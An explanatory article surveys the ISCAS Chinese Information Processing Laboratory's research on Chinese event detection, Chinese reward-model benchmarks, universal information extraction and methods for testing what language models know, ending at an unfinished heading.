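# The ISCAS Chinese Information Processing Laboratory and its research on large language models

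## What is the laboratory, and what has it done for Chinese-language research?

The Chinese Information Processing Laboratory is a research group at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing. Its researchers work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and in recent years mostly on large language models. ISCAS dates from 1 March 1985. According to a profile of the institute published by RISC-V International, a chip-standards association, state key laboratories and national engineering research centres lead its basic research.

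The affiliation on the laboratory's papers has changed over the years, so the people are a more reliable guide to its work. The institute's repository lists *Word Alignment of English-Chinese Bilingual Corpus Based on Chunks* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2000) under a "Chinese Information Processing Center" at ISCAS, and *ACL HLT 2011会议评述*, a conference report by Han (2011), under the institute's engineering research centre for fundamental software. The laboratory's present name appears on a 2025 paper discussed below.

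Four of them matter most here: Sun Le, Han Xianpei, Lin Hongyu and Lu Yaojie, who put their family names last on English papers. Lin's position is the best documented. A staff page at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences lists Lin as an associate researcher in a specially appointed post at the laboratory, with a 2020 doctorate and interests in language models and information extraction. The ranks for Sun and Han come from X-MOL, an unofficial online directory of academics, which lists Sun as a full researcher (roughly a professor) since March 2010 and Han since October 2018. Lu's rank is less clear. All four still work together and co-wrote *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that go on reasoning about problems beyond their ability.

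The academy has another language group, at its Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), which outsiders easily confuse with the ISCAS laboratory. The ICT/CAS NLP Group belongs to a different parent laboratory and works mainly on machine translation and dialogue. That group, not the ISCAS laboratory, won the 2019 best-long-paper award from ACL, the field's leading conference. Researchers at the two institutes know each other's work. Sun and ICT's Liu Qun were both among the guest editors who signed Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Introduction to the Special Issue on Chinese Language Processing* (2011).

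The laboratory has close ties to the Chinese Information Processing Society of China, the national association for the field since 1981. The proceedings of the *CIPS-SIGHAN Joint Conference on Chinese Language Processing*, edited by Sun and Chen (2010), list the Society at the institute's address, No. 4, Zhongguancun South 4th Street, with an ISCAS e-mail address. X-MOL lists Sun as the Society's vice-president and secretary-general from December 2011. Lin has received a doctoral thesis award and a first prize for science and technology from the Society.

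Companies fund some of the laboratory's research and co-author some of its papers. Lin's staff page lists projects under a Baidu fund and a Tencent WeChat fund. In 2017 Han, Lin, Lu and Sun entered an international evaluation of extraction systems as a joint team with the search company Sogou. The 2025 paper has five authors from Xiaohongshu, which runs the Chinese social network of the same name.

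### One word, two events

Researchers have long argued over how far Chinese needs methods of its own. Liu (2002), in *汉语词法分析和句法分析技术综述*, a survey lecture on analysing Chinese words and sentences, named several peculiarities of the language. Chinese is written in characters, of which more than 3,000 are common. It has no spaces between words, so the word is not, strictly, a unit of written Chinese. Words hardly change form, and nothing formal marks the main verb. But Liu also warned against overstating these differences, because the techniques that work for Chinese are essentially the same as those for other languages. The laboratory's best-documented early contribution fits both points, since it uses ordinary neural-network parts but changes the unit they operate on.

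Event detection is a step in information extraction, the task of turning plain text into structured records of entities, relations and events. A system has to find the expression that signals an event (the trigger) and name the event's type. In "Henry was injured, and then passed away soon", the triggers are "injured" for an Injure event and "passed away" for a Die event. Around 2018, the usual neural method assigned each word in a sentence an event type or none.

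A program that processes Chinese must first split each sentence into words, and it often splits in the wrong places. *Nugget Proposal Networks for Chinese Event Detection* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of 并购, a single word meaning "acquire and merge". The character 并 signals a merger of organisations and 购 signals a transfer of ownership, so a system that assigns one label per word cannot identify both events. Conversely, a word segmenter splits 受了伤, "was injured", into three words, 受, 了 and 伤, which together signal one event. In ACE2005, a standard collection of hand-labelled documents, about 15% of Chinese triggers (the text that signals an event) did not coincide with a word. In the Rich ERE collection, nearly 25% did not, and most of those were only part of a word.

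The four researchers wrote the paper without other co-authors, and it carries the name of ISCAS's State Key Laboratory of Computer Science. They stopped using the word as the unit of decision. For each character, their network picks the whole trigger, or "nugget", to which that character belongs. More than 98.5% of triggers have at most three characters, so a given character can sit in one span of length one, two spans of length two or three spans of length three. The network scores these six candidates, plus a seventh option for characters that belong to no trigger, and takes the highest. At 伤 it should choose "third character of a three-character trigger", which yields 受了伤, and at 购 it should choose the one-character span. A second component then assigns the event type.

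This works because Chinese triggers have regular internal patterns. 受了伤 and 挨了打 ("was beaten") are both verb, auxiliary, noun, and 枪杀 ("kill by shooting") and 砍杀 ("hack to death") are both manner plus verb. But characters alone are ambiguous. 杀 means "kill", but it also occurs in 杀青 ("completed"). The network therefore computes features from both the characters and the words of the sentence, and mixes the two sets in learned proportions. It learns separate mixtures for the span chooser, which depends more on characters, and the type classifier, which depends more on words.

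The network proposes a complete trigger at each character, so one error doesn't necessarily make it miss the trigger. If it wrongly rejects 了 but is correct at 受 or 伤, it still outputs the full trigger. Earlier character-based systems marked each character as the beginning, inside or outside of a trigger, and had to mark every one correctly. The drawback of the newer method is that it also keeps wrong proposals, although Lin and colleagues found overlapping proposals to be very rare.

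They tested the design on ACE2005 and on the Chinese part of a 2017 international evaluation. The clearest evidence is recall on the 2017 data, the percentage of true triggers that each system found, split by how the trigger lined up with words:

| System | Exactly one word | Part of a word | Across words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word network | 59.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, with a correction table from the training data | 57.36 | 23.28 | 0.00 |
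| Character-by-character marking | 48.65 | 29.13 | 8.54 |
| Nugget Proposal Networks | 56.47 | 42.66 | 26.58 |

The system improved on the cases where the argument implies it should, and did slightly worse on the easy ones. It still missed nearly three-quarters of the triggers that ran across words. The improvement on the whole task, finding triggers and naming their types, was modest because most triggers are single words. The usual score is F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported triggers that are correct). It rose from 63.2 for the best earlier system to 64.8 on ACE2005, and from 50.64 to 52.15 on the 2017 data.

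Those numbers are now out of date. The 2018 network was small and built for one task in one language, and the laboratory has since moved on to universal information extraction, in which one model handles many kinds of facts. The problem the laboratory had identified was still real, and specific to how Chinese is written.

### Judging answers in Chinese

Understanding the laboratory's later work requires a few terms. A language model is a neural network that predicts what is likely to follow a given piece of text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. A large language model (LLM) is one trained on very large amounts of text. The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses large general collections. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Alignment is training that aims to make the model behave as its developers and users intend. A benchmark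 is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The laboratory has built several benchmarks, including a bilingual one for models that answer from retrieved documents.

Much alignment work relies on a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt (the text a user enters) and an answer, and returns a score. Answers that people prefer should score higher. Developers can train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or use it to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, errors in the scores affect the answers users see.

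By early 2025, most reward models and most of the data for building and testing them were in English. Chinese data sets were small or limited to particular subjects. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) set out to supply both a test and a training set in Chinese. Seven of the twelve authors, including Sun, Han, Lin and Lu, belong to the laboratory.

The test, CheemsBench, has 1,146 prompts from existing Chinese data sets and 1,346 instructions from real users. For each prompt, the team collected five answers from a range of Chinese and American models. Annotators compared the answers three at a time, in five overlapping groups, with different people judging different groups. Human verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The team merged the answers in each such loop into a tie, which produced a consistent ranking. About a fifth of the human verdicts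 conflicted with the final rankings. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made the same comparisons, the figure was 26% on the existing prompts and 32% on the user instructions.

Wen and colleagues scored reward models in two ways. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, so guessing yields about 50%. Exact match counts the prompts for which the model ranks every pair correctly, which is much harder because each prompt has around seven pairs.

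The best existing model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached about 75% accuracy on both kinds of prompt in CheemsBench, with exact match rates of 33% and 31%. It scored 94% on RewardBench, a widely used English test. One small model that scored 88% on RewardBench did slightly worse than guessing on CheemsBench. Wen and colleagues reasonably interpret the drop as room for improvement in Chinese. However, the drop does not measure the effect of language alone, because CheemsBench also has different prompts and more answers per prompt, and it has no English version.

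For the training set, CheemsPreference, the team gathered 27,861 user instructions with about five answers each. People ranked the answers for 3,260 prompts, which gave 38,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the larger set pair by pair, which gave some 332,000. The team then trained a first reward model on the human rankings and used it to filter out GPT-4o judgements until no loops remained (such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A). They also balanced how often the longer and the shorter answer won, so that the model would not simply learn to favour longer answers.

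Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r is the score, x the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the other, the loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. A further term penalises large scores to keep training stable.

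The finished model scored 86% accuracy on the existing prompts and 83% on the user instructions. The team's results from training on parts of the data are more informative. The overall score for these results averages accuracy and exact match over both kinds of prompt, and the best earlier model scored 0.535.

| Training data | CheemsBench, overall | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 0.647 | 0.897 |
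| GPT-4o verdicts, unprocessed | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o verdicts, balanced for length | 0.571 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o verdicts, filtered by the human-trained model | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o verdicts, balanced and filtered | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human rankings plus processed GPT-4o verdicts | 0.657 | 0.919 |

The human rankings made up about a tenth of the comparisons but accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the Chinese test. The GPT-4o verdicts added 0.010 to the Chinese score and somewhat more to the English one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences mean little.

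Another comparison casts some doubt on the idea that Chinese models mainly lacked Chinese data. Wen and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on older data sets in English and Chinese. The best English set, UltraFeedback, gave 77% and 75% accuracy on the Chinese test, while the best older Chinese set gave 73% and 68%. UltraFeedback also roughly matched the new Chinese prompts with unprocessed GPT-4o verdicts (78% and 74%). Careful human judgement of Chinese answers therefore improved accuracy far more than Chinese text alone, which helped very little.

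Some of that advantage probably arises because the human part of the training set follows the same annotation procedure as CheemsBench, so a model trained on it learns the conventions used to score the benchmark. As a partial check, Wen and colleagues used each of 26 other reward models to pick the best of 32 answers, then compared the quality of the picks with the models' benchmark scores. CheemsBench scores tracked that quality better than scores from RewardBench or from a version of CheemsBench labelled by GPT-4o. This supports using CheemsBench to choose reward models, though the human-judged part of the check used only 87 instructions. Wen and colleagues did not use the new reward model to train a chat model in the paper.

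The labels also reflect a particular idea of a good answer, which developers adopt when they align a model with these data. Twenty-nine professional annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, labelled the data using written guidelines on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. The harmlessness guidelines include privacy, the avoidance of discrimination, and adherence to "core socialist values and social ethics". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not represent all regions or groups.

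## How did it make one model extract many kinds of facts from text?

The laboratory's 2018 detector for Chinese events could only find triggers and name their types. A full extraction system at that time needed several such models. Between 2021 and 2023, the laboratory developed designs in which one model handles all the tasks and takes a list of the kinds of facts to find as part of its input.

Information extraction produces several kinds of records. An entity is a span of text with a type, such as "Steve" labeled as a person. A relation links two entities, as in "Steve works for Apple". An event record has a type, a trigger and arguments, which are the people, places and times that fill the event's roles. The schema lists the types and roles that a system has to find, and a hospital's schema would be very different from a bank's.

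The F1 score combines precision P and recall R by the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a text contains ten facts and a system reports eight, six of them correct. Then P is 6/8, or 0.75, R is 6/10, or 0.6, and F1 is 0.67, which many papers print as 67. F1 stays close to the lower of P and R, so a system gains little by reporting everything or by reporting only what is obvious. An entity usually counts as correct only if its type and exact position are both correct.

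### Writing events out as text

Each extraction task had its own model because the outputs have different structures. An entity is one labelled span, a relation joins two entities, and an event can have many arguments, with different roles for each event type. Event extraction often took a chain of models for entities, triggers and arguments. Each model needed its own detailed labels, and a missed trigger caused errors in the later steps.

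*Text2Event* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the chain with one network that takes a sentence and outputs its events. In one example, a man returned to Los Angeles from Mexico after bounty hunters captured him. The correct output begins with `(Transport returned (Artifact The man) (Destination Los Angeles) (Origin Mexico))`, followed by an Arrest-Jail event with the trigger "capture". The brackets encode a tree, with the event type at the top and words from the sentence as the leaves. Because the output is text, the team could start from T5, an existing language model that turns one text into another. Training needs only sentences paired with their event records, not a label for every word.

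A text generator can also produce an event type that does not exist or leave a record unfinished. Text2Event prevents this by restricting the choices at every step to those that the schema and the sentence allow. After "(Transfer", for instance, the next word can only be "Ownership" or "Money", because only two event types in the schema begin with "Transfer".

On English ACE2005 documents, Text2Event scored 71.9 for triggers and 53.8 for arguments. The best earlier system, OneIE, scored 74.7 and 56.8, but it also used word-level and entity labels. Text2Event was better at applying what it had learned about triggers to new event types. When Lu and colleagues trained it on the ten most common event types and then on the other 23, its trigger score on the 23 was 3.7 points higher than without the first stage. OneIE's trigger score did not improve, although both systems gained more than three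 points on arguments. Replacing the names of types and roles with meaningless symbols lowered Text2Event's trigger score by more than 13 points, because the network could no longer use what T5 had already learned about words like "attack".

### UIE: the schema as part of the input

A year later, the laboratory and the search company Baidu extended this approach to other kinds of extraction with a system called UIE (universal information extraction). Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Unified Structure Generation for Universal Information Extraction*. UIE reduces every task to two operations: spotting, which finds a span of text and gives it a type, and associating, which connects another span to it through a role.

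The output uses a notation the team named the structured extraction language. A spotted span has the form `(type: span)`, and associated spans go inside it, as in `(person: Steve (work for: Apple))`. Entities need only the outer part, while relations and events use both, however many arguments there are.

The input starts with a schema prompt, or "structural schema instructor". The prompt lists the types to spot and then the roles to associate, with a marker before each item and another before the text. The table shows how two schemas work on the paper's example sentence, "Steve became CEO of Apple in 1997."

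| Schema | Types to spot | Roles to associate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | person, organization, time | none | `((person: Steve) (organization: Apple) (time: 1997))` |
| Event | start position | employee, employer | `((start position: became (employee: Steve) (employer: Apple)))` |

Both rows use the same sentence with different prompts. In the second row, "became" is the trigger because it signals that someone starts a job. If the schema also listed time as a role, the event would include `(time: 1997)`.

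UIE generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token, p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, s, x), depends on the schema prompt s, the text x and the tokens before it, and the probability of the output y is the product of these probabilities. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the correct output's probability, which makes that output more likely.

Before fine-tuning, the team pre-trained T5 further on three kinds of data and added the three losses together:

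- The pair loss, −log p(y | s, x), trains the model to turn text into structure. The examples are sentences from English Wikipedia matched with facts from Wikidata, a public database.
- The record loss, −log p(y), uses records without any text. It trains only the decoder, the half of the network that writes, to produce well-formed structures.
- The text loss, −log p(x″ | x′), is T5's original exercise of restoring missing text, where x′ is a passage with about 15% removed and x″ is the missing part. It keeps the model from forgetting what ordinary words mean.

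Removing the text loss hurt event extraction most, lowering the argument score from 57.3 to 54.2 on development data. Removing the pair loss lowered scores on all tasks, usually by about a point.

Lu and colleagues found that the model memorised the facts in its training data when the pre-training prompts listed only the types and roles that the sentence contained. They therefore added up to ten wrong types and ten wrong roles to each prompt, such as "vehicle" and "located in" for a sentence about Steve's job, and left the correct output unchanged, so that the model has to check each item against the text.

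A related problem arises because the model always continues from a correct partial output during fine-tuning, but in use it continues from whatever it has just written. Once it has written "(facility:", it is likely to add some span from the sentence, even if the sentence mentions no facility. The team therefore inserted some wrong labels into the training outputs with NULL as their value, as in `((person: Steve (work for: Apple)) (facility: NULL))`. This teaches the model to write NULL after a wrong label, and the program then discards the unit. In a test with ten training sentences per entity type, the change raised precision from 68.1 to 79.5 and F1 from 66.1 to 75.9.

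### How much UIE improved extraction

The team tested UIE on 13 data sets and four tasks: extracting entities, relations, events and sentiment (which opinion a review expresses about which feature). With full training sets, they reported an average gain of 1.42 F1 points over the best specialised systems. The gain was 2.4 to 4.8 points on the four sets of reviews but averaged only about 0.8 on the other ten scores, two of which were slightly below those of the specialised systems. The team did not test the pre-trained model on one data set, NYT, which overlapped with its pre-training data.

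Each data set also had its own fine-tuned copy of UIE, so "one model" here means a shared design and starting point rather than a single trained system that does everything.

UIE helped more when labelled data were scarce. The table compares the smaller version of UIE with a T5 model that had extra training on tasks such as summarisation. The few-shot columns average results from one, five and ten training sentences per type, and the other columns average results from 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set.

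| Task | T5, few-shot | UIE, few-shot | T5, 1–10% | UIE, 1–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 48.4 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| Relations | 24.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 47.2 |
| Event triggers | 43.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 52.5 |
| Event arguments | 21.0 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 25.3 | 36.7 | 43.7 |

Using the schema prompt in pre-training added an average of 4.2 points to the few-shot scores and 3.3 to the others. These are large improvements, but many scores are still too low for practical use. With one training sentence per type, UIE scored 46 on entities and only 12 on event arguments.

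### Matching instead of writing

Generating structures has several drawbacks. The model writes one token after another, so it cannot produce all the facts at once. It also outputs words without their positions, so UIE has to search the sentence for them afterwards, though this caused errors in fewer than 0.5% of cases. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which other generative extractors had worse problems, such as inventing entities or changing words from the input.

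The laboratory and Baidu raised another objection to their own design. A generator hides how it connects labels to text, which makes it hard to predict when its skills will carry over to a new schema. In response, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Information Extraction as Unified Semantic Matching*, presented USM, which writes nothing. It reads the schema and the text together and scores possible links between their tokens. For the sentence "Monet was born in Paris, the capital of France", it makes three kinds of link:

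1. Links between text tokens mark out spans and pairs. A link from "born" to "in" marks the span "born in", and links between "Monet" and "Paris" mark them as a related pair.
2. Links from labels to text name the spans. "Person" links to "Monet", and "birth place" links to "Paris".
3. Links from text to labels attach the first member of a pair to its relation, so "Monet" links to "birth place".

Together, the links give the fact (Monet, birth place, Paris). USM computes all the links in parallel and builds every answer from words in the text and labels in the schema.

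Fewer than 1% of the possible links are real, so a model could achieve a low ordinary loss by rejecting everything. For each kind of link, USM uses the loss log(1 + Σ e^(−s)) + log(1 + Σ e^s), where s is a link's score. The first sum covers real links and the second covers false ones. Real links with low scores dominate the first sum and false links with high scores dominate the second, so the many false links that are easy to reject have little effect.

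USM averaged 73.35 across the data sets, while the best earlier results on each averaged 72.05 and UIE averaged 71.75. Lou and colleagues also trained one copy of USM on most of the data sets together. It averaged 72.11, while the best earlier results on the same sets averaged 71.34, so a single trained system could do all four tasks about as well as specialized systems. In few-shot tests, USM beat a version of UIE pre-trained on the same data by an average of 5.11 points.

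The team also tested USM on extracting relations without training it on the target data set. It scored 26.0, while GPT-3, a general model nearly 500 times larger, scored 18.1. Both scores are poor, and GPT-3 dates from 2020.

### What Baidu released under the name UIE

Baidu's open-source language toolkit, PaddleNLP, includes a tool named UIE, but it does not use the paper's design. The released model's page, PaddlePaddle's *uie-base*, repeats the paper's description of a text-to-structure generator but then calls the models "extractive". In the PaddleNLP code, the UIE class consists of ERNIE, Baidu's own text encoder, and two small layers that give each token a probability of starting or ending an answer. It has no decoder and does not generate structured text.

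The tool still takes the schema as input. A usage example in PaddleNLP (2022) asks for a person with a company and a position, and gives the model the sentence "In 1997, Steve was excited to become the CEO of Apple." The output lists "Steve", "Apple" and "CEO", each with its location in the text and a probability. The locations make the answers easy to trace back to the text, as in USM, though the tool doesn't use USM's links either. The tool's popularity or accuracy is therefore not evidence for the paper's generation method.

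### Extractors and general LLMs

A general LLM can now read a schema in a prompt and return a structured answer without fine-tuning, but in tests published in 2026, such models still scored well below extractors trained for the task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to classify relations. It averaged 0.83 F1 on general text, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, both given a minimal prompt and no examples.

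RoBERTa, an older kind of encoder, also beat both commercial models after training on the task. Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the advantage to the training and warn against inferring that small models are inherently stronger. Training on labelled data also teaches a model the annotators' conventions, such as which of two similar relations to choose, and a minimal prompt leaves these out. Fuller instructions with examples might well narrow the gap, as might the stronger models released since.

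Open models show a similar gap. In *Agents-K1* (2026), a general model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.64 for entities on CoNLL2003 and 0.48 for relations on CoNLL04. UIE scored 0.93 and 0.75 on the same data sets in 2022 after fine-tuning, although the scoring rules may differ. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), the best of seven open models scored only 0.49 for entities and 0.53 for relations with a basic prompt.

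A universal extractor would be most useful for a new schema with no labelled examples, but this case is also harder. Wang and colleagues built CALON, a small encoder that scores spans against a schema much as USM does, and tested it on 40 benchmarks without training on any of them. It averaged 61.5 for entities, ahead of the other extractors in the comparison. But it averaged only 36.0 for relations on CrossRE, a collection covering six subject areas, and 11.5 for event arguments when it had to find the triggers itself. The main comparison includes no prompted frontier LLM, so it cannot show whether CALON or prompting such a model is better for new schemas. The two approaches also overlap, since LLMs labelled much of CALON's training data.

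Fine-tuning can also turn LLMs into specialised extractors. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares fine-tuned LLMs with BERT, another older encoder, on medical text. Two of the LLMs beat the BERT models, and LLMs with 27 billion parameters came close to those with 70 billion. The smallest LLM, with 1.8 billion parameters, did worse than BERT.

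## How can one tell what a language model knows?

UIE and USM find facts in text that the user supplies. A language model can also answer questions without such text, using what it retained in its parameters from training. A correct answer does not prove that the model knows the fact, because it may have guessed or seen the question before. The laboratory has studied this problem since 2021, first by testing models and later by examining how they acquire facts.

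### Filling in the blank

A masked language model learns by predicting words hidden in a text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Because BERT can fill any blank, researchers can test it for facts with sentences like "Dante was born in ___". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicts the missing word in a sentence that expresses the fact.

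The main part of LAMA has about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, spread over 41 relations such as place of birth and official language, each with one hand-written sentence pattern, or prompt. BERT-large, the larger of two versions, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, although it received sentences stating the facts and extra help with matching names. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace databases built by extraction. They also cautioned that a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22%, and that BERT might have learned which words occur together without learning the facts.

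The laboratory and Tencent's WeChat team followed up on that doubt. If many people in a test were born in London, a model that answers "London" for everyone will do fairly well. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore built WIKI-UNI, a data set in which all the answers to a relation are equally common. They sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations, removed those whose answers BERT could not produce as a single token, and counted how often each remaining answer occurred. They then dropped every answer that was rarer than the median and kept only the median number of facts for each of the others. If the median for birthplaces were five, each remaining city would be the birthplace of exactly five people. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts.

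| BERT-large | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five commonest answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Facts covered by the five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Precision (right answer ranked first) | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The correct answers were very different in the two data sets, but BERT's predictions hardly changed. For more than half of the relations, the distributions of its predictions on the two sets had a correlation above 0.8.

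The fall in precision probably has a second cause. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, and LAMA's facts come from a collection that pairs each fact with a Wikipedia sentence. WIKI-UNI draws on Wikidata as a whole, so it may contain more facts that were not in BERT's training data. Still, BERT was doing more than repeating the same few answers, since giving the most common answer every time would score under 2% on WIKI-UNI.

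### Hiding the subject

To find out where BERT's predictions came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the answer. They gave BERT "___ was born in ___" and recorded its probabilities for the second blank, which could depend only on the wording of the prompt. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for real subjects. The team called this "guided guessing", meaning that the prompt makes some answers likely and the subject moderately shifts their probabilities.

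This explains some odd results from the search for better prompts that followed LAMA. For citizenship, the hand-written prompt "x is y citizen" scored 0.00, while "x returned to y", which another team had mined from text, scored 43.58. Although returning to a country says little about citizenship, "returned to" is often followed by a country, and the countries BERT favours there are similar to LAMA's common answers. The hand-written prompt calls for another kind of word, presumably "a" or an adjective like "French", which counts as wrong if the expected answer is "France". Similarly, when the task was to predict where a person worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.25 and "x used to work in y" scored 11.01.

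The team used KL divergence to compare the distribution of answers a prompt favoured with the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the citizenship relation, the divergence was 24.67 with the hand-written prompt and 6.32 with the mined one. Averaged over all relations, the prompts with the smallest divergence also had the highest precision. Cao and colleagues concluded that LAMA scores had mostly measured how well a prompt fitted the data set.

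Later work supports this conclusion for some prompts more than others. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) calculated the score a model would get by always giving the answer that the prompt alone favours. With the smaller BERT-base, the most heavily tuned prompts scored about 16.5% on LAMA this way and under 2% on WIKI-UNI. Hand-written prompts scored only 5.2% on LAMA this way, but reached 37.1% when BERT could see the subject and had to choose among answers of the right type. A single favourite answer therefore can't explain most of the hand-written prompts' success.

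Tuned prompts also keep some of their advantage over hand-written ones when the answers are balanced. On WIKI-UNI, *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) reports about 22% for tuned prompts and 14.8% for hand-written ones. Xu and colleagues, who used other tuned prompts and allowed only answers of the right type, found a smaller gap (23.1% against 20.0%). Tuning may therefore help partly by steering the model toward the right type of answer.

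### What examples and added text contribute

Users often put worked examples in a prompt, as in "Obama was born in Hawaii. Steve Jobs was born in ___." Ten such examples raised BERT-large's precision on LAMA from 30.36% to 36.23%. Cao and colleagues identified the type of answer that each relation needs, such as a city or a religion, and ranked the correct answer among candidates of that type only. With the examples, its rank rose in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and stayed the same in 35%, which is close to random. The examples helped BERT give the right type of answer but barely helped it choose among answers of that type. With the failed citizenship prompt, the examples raised the share of predictions that were countries by 84 percentage points and precision by 43.

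Adding a paragraph from a search system raised overall precision to 41.44%. Precision rose from 34.83% to 64.13% when the paragraph contained the answer and fell from 25.37% to 23.26% when it did not. With the answer blanked out of the paragraph, overall precision was still 35.66%, and the paragraphs helped most when BERT could infer the answer from the remaining text. The team called both effects answer leakage. Leakage spoils a test of what the model already knows, but retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched documents, depends on it.

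### From BERT to current LLMs

Cao and colleagues found much the same with RoBERTa-large, another masked model, and left GPT-type models to later work. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, studied three of these, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling the fact or inferring it from a Swedish-sounding name. Researchers had often studied how models recall facts using a set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of those completions probably relied on shortcuts such as names or the wording of the prompt.

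The team also asked the models about invented people, about whom there was nothing to recall, and collected thousands of confident answers. The models did recall some real facts, though. The team counted a fact as recalled if the answer was correct, stayed the same across several wordings, showed no sign of a shortcut and concerned a well-known subject. They found 191 such facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for the larger Llama 2. These counts do not show how often each model recalls or guesses, because the team selected clear cases.

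Shortcuts can also come from the training text. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated that BERT-large was about 20 percentage points more likely to predict an answer if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. For some of their prompts, that answer was wrong. They didn't retrain the models on altered text, so the estimate assumes that they accounted for every other relevant factor.

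The BERT percentages are weak evidence about a 2026 LLM, which is far larger and can write whole sentences or decline to answer, but the warning about tests still applies. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) points out that a model with strong reasoning can make "educated guesses" on multiple-choice questions about unfamiliar subjects. This problem should get worse as models get better at reasoning.

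### StructEval: many questions about one point

Benchmarks also circulate online, so a model may have seen the questions in training. *StructEval* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) addressed both guessing and memorisation by replacing each question with a group of questions about the same point. Boxi Cao had also led the 2021 study. For *StructEval*, the laboratory worked with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

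Suppose the original question is "Which one is not a variety of apple?" GPT-3.5 first identifies the point being tested, here apple cultivars. The system then builds two sets of questions:

- The first set covers six levels of understanding from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme used in education: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. GPT-3.5 writes questions for each level from Wikipedia passages. The system discards questions that make no sense without the passage, questions that a model cannot answer correctly even with it, and questions that every model in a test pool gets right.
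- The second set covers concepts that a person would need to understand to answer the original question. The system looks up facts about them in Wikidata and turns these into questions. The wrong options belong to the same narrow category as the right one, so a model can't succeed just by recognising the type of answer.

The team applied this to three existing benchmarks. The largest, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the team turned 13,100 of them into 168,900. People checked 200 new questions per benchmark and found that 94.5% to 98% had the correct answer marked.

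To simulate a leak, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned five models twice, once with the original test questions in the training data and once with unrelated questions. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, LLaMA-2-13B.

| Version of MMLU | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 59.27 | 90.98 |
| Paraphrased questions | 58.20 | 86.05 |
| Answer options reordered | 58.94 | 78.04 |
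| StructEval | 56.53 | 57.32 |

Models that had memorised the original answers gained almost no advantage on new questions about the same points, but they kept most of their advantage when the original questions were only reworded. Only the original questions had leaked in this test. StructEval's own questions are now public and could leak in the same way, so its protection depends on generating new ones regularly.

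The team also tested whether StructEval gives more consistent rankings than the original MMLU questions. They drew 15 MMLU subjects at random 10,000 times and ranked 13 models on each draw. The most common ranking of all 13 models appeared in 1.24% of draws with the original questions and 33.17% with StructEval. Some of this improvement probably comes from size, since StructEval has about 13 times as many questions and larger samples give steadier averages. A fairer comparison would use the same number of ordinary questions.

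The method has other limits. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the team left out subjects that depend on calculation or formal logic. GPT-3.5, which generated the questions, was weak at this task by later standards, though the team used GPT-4o-mini for a newer version.

### Does fine-tuning add knowledge?

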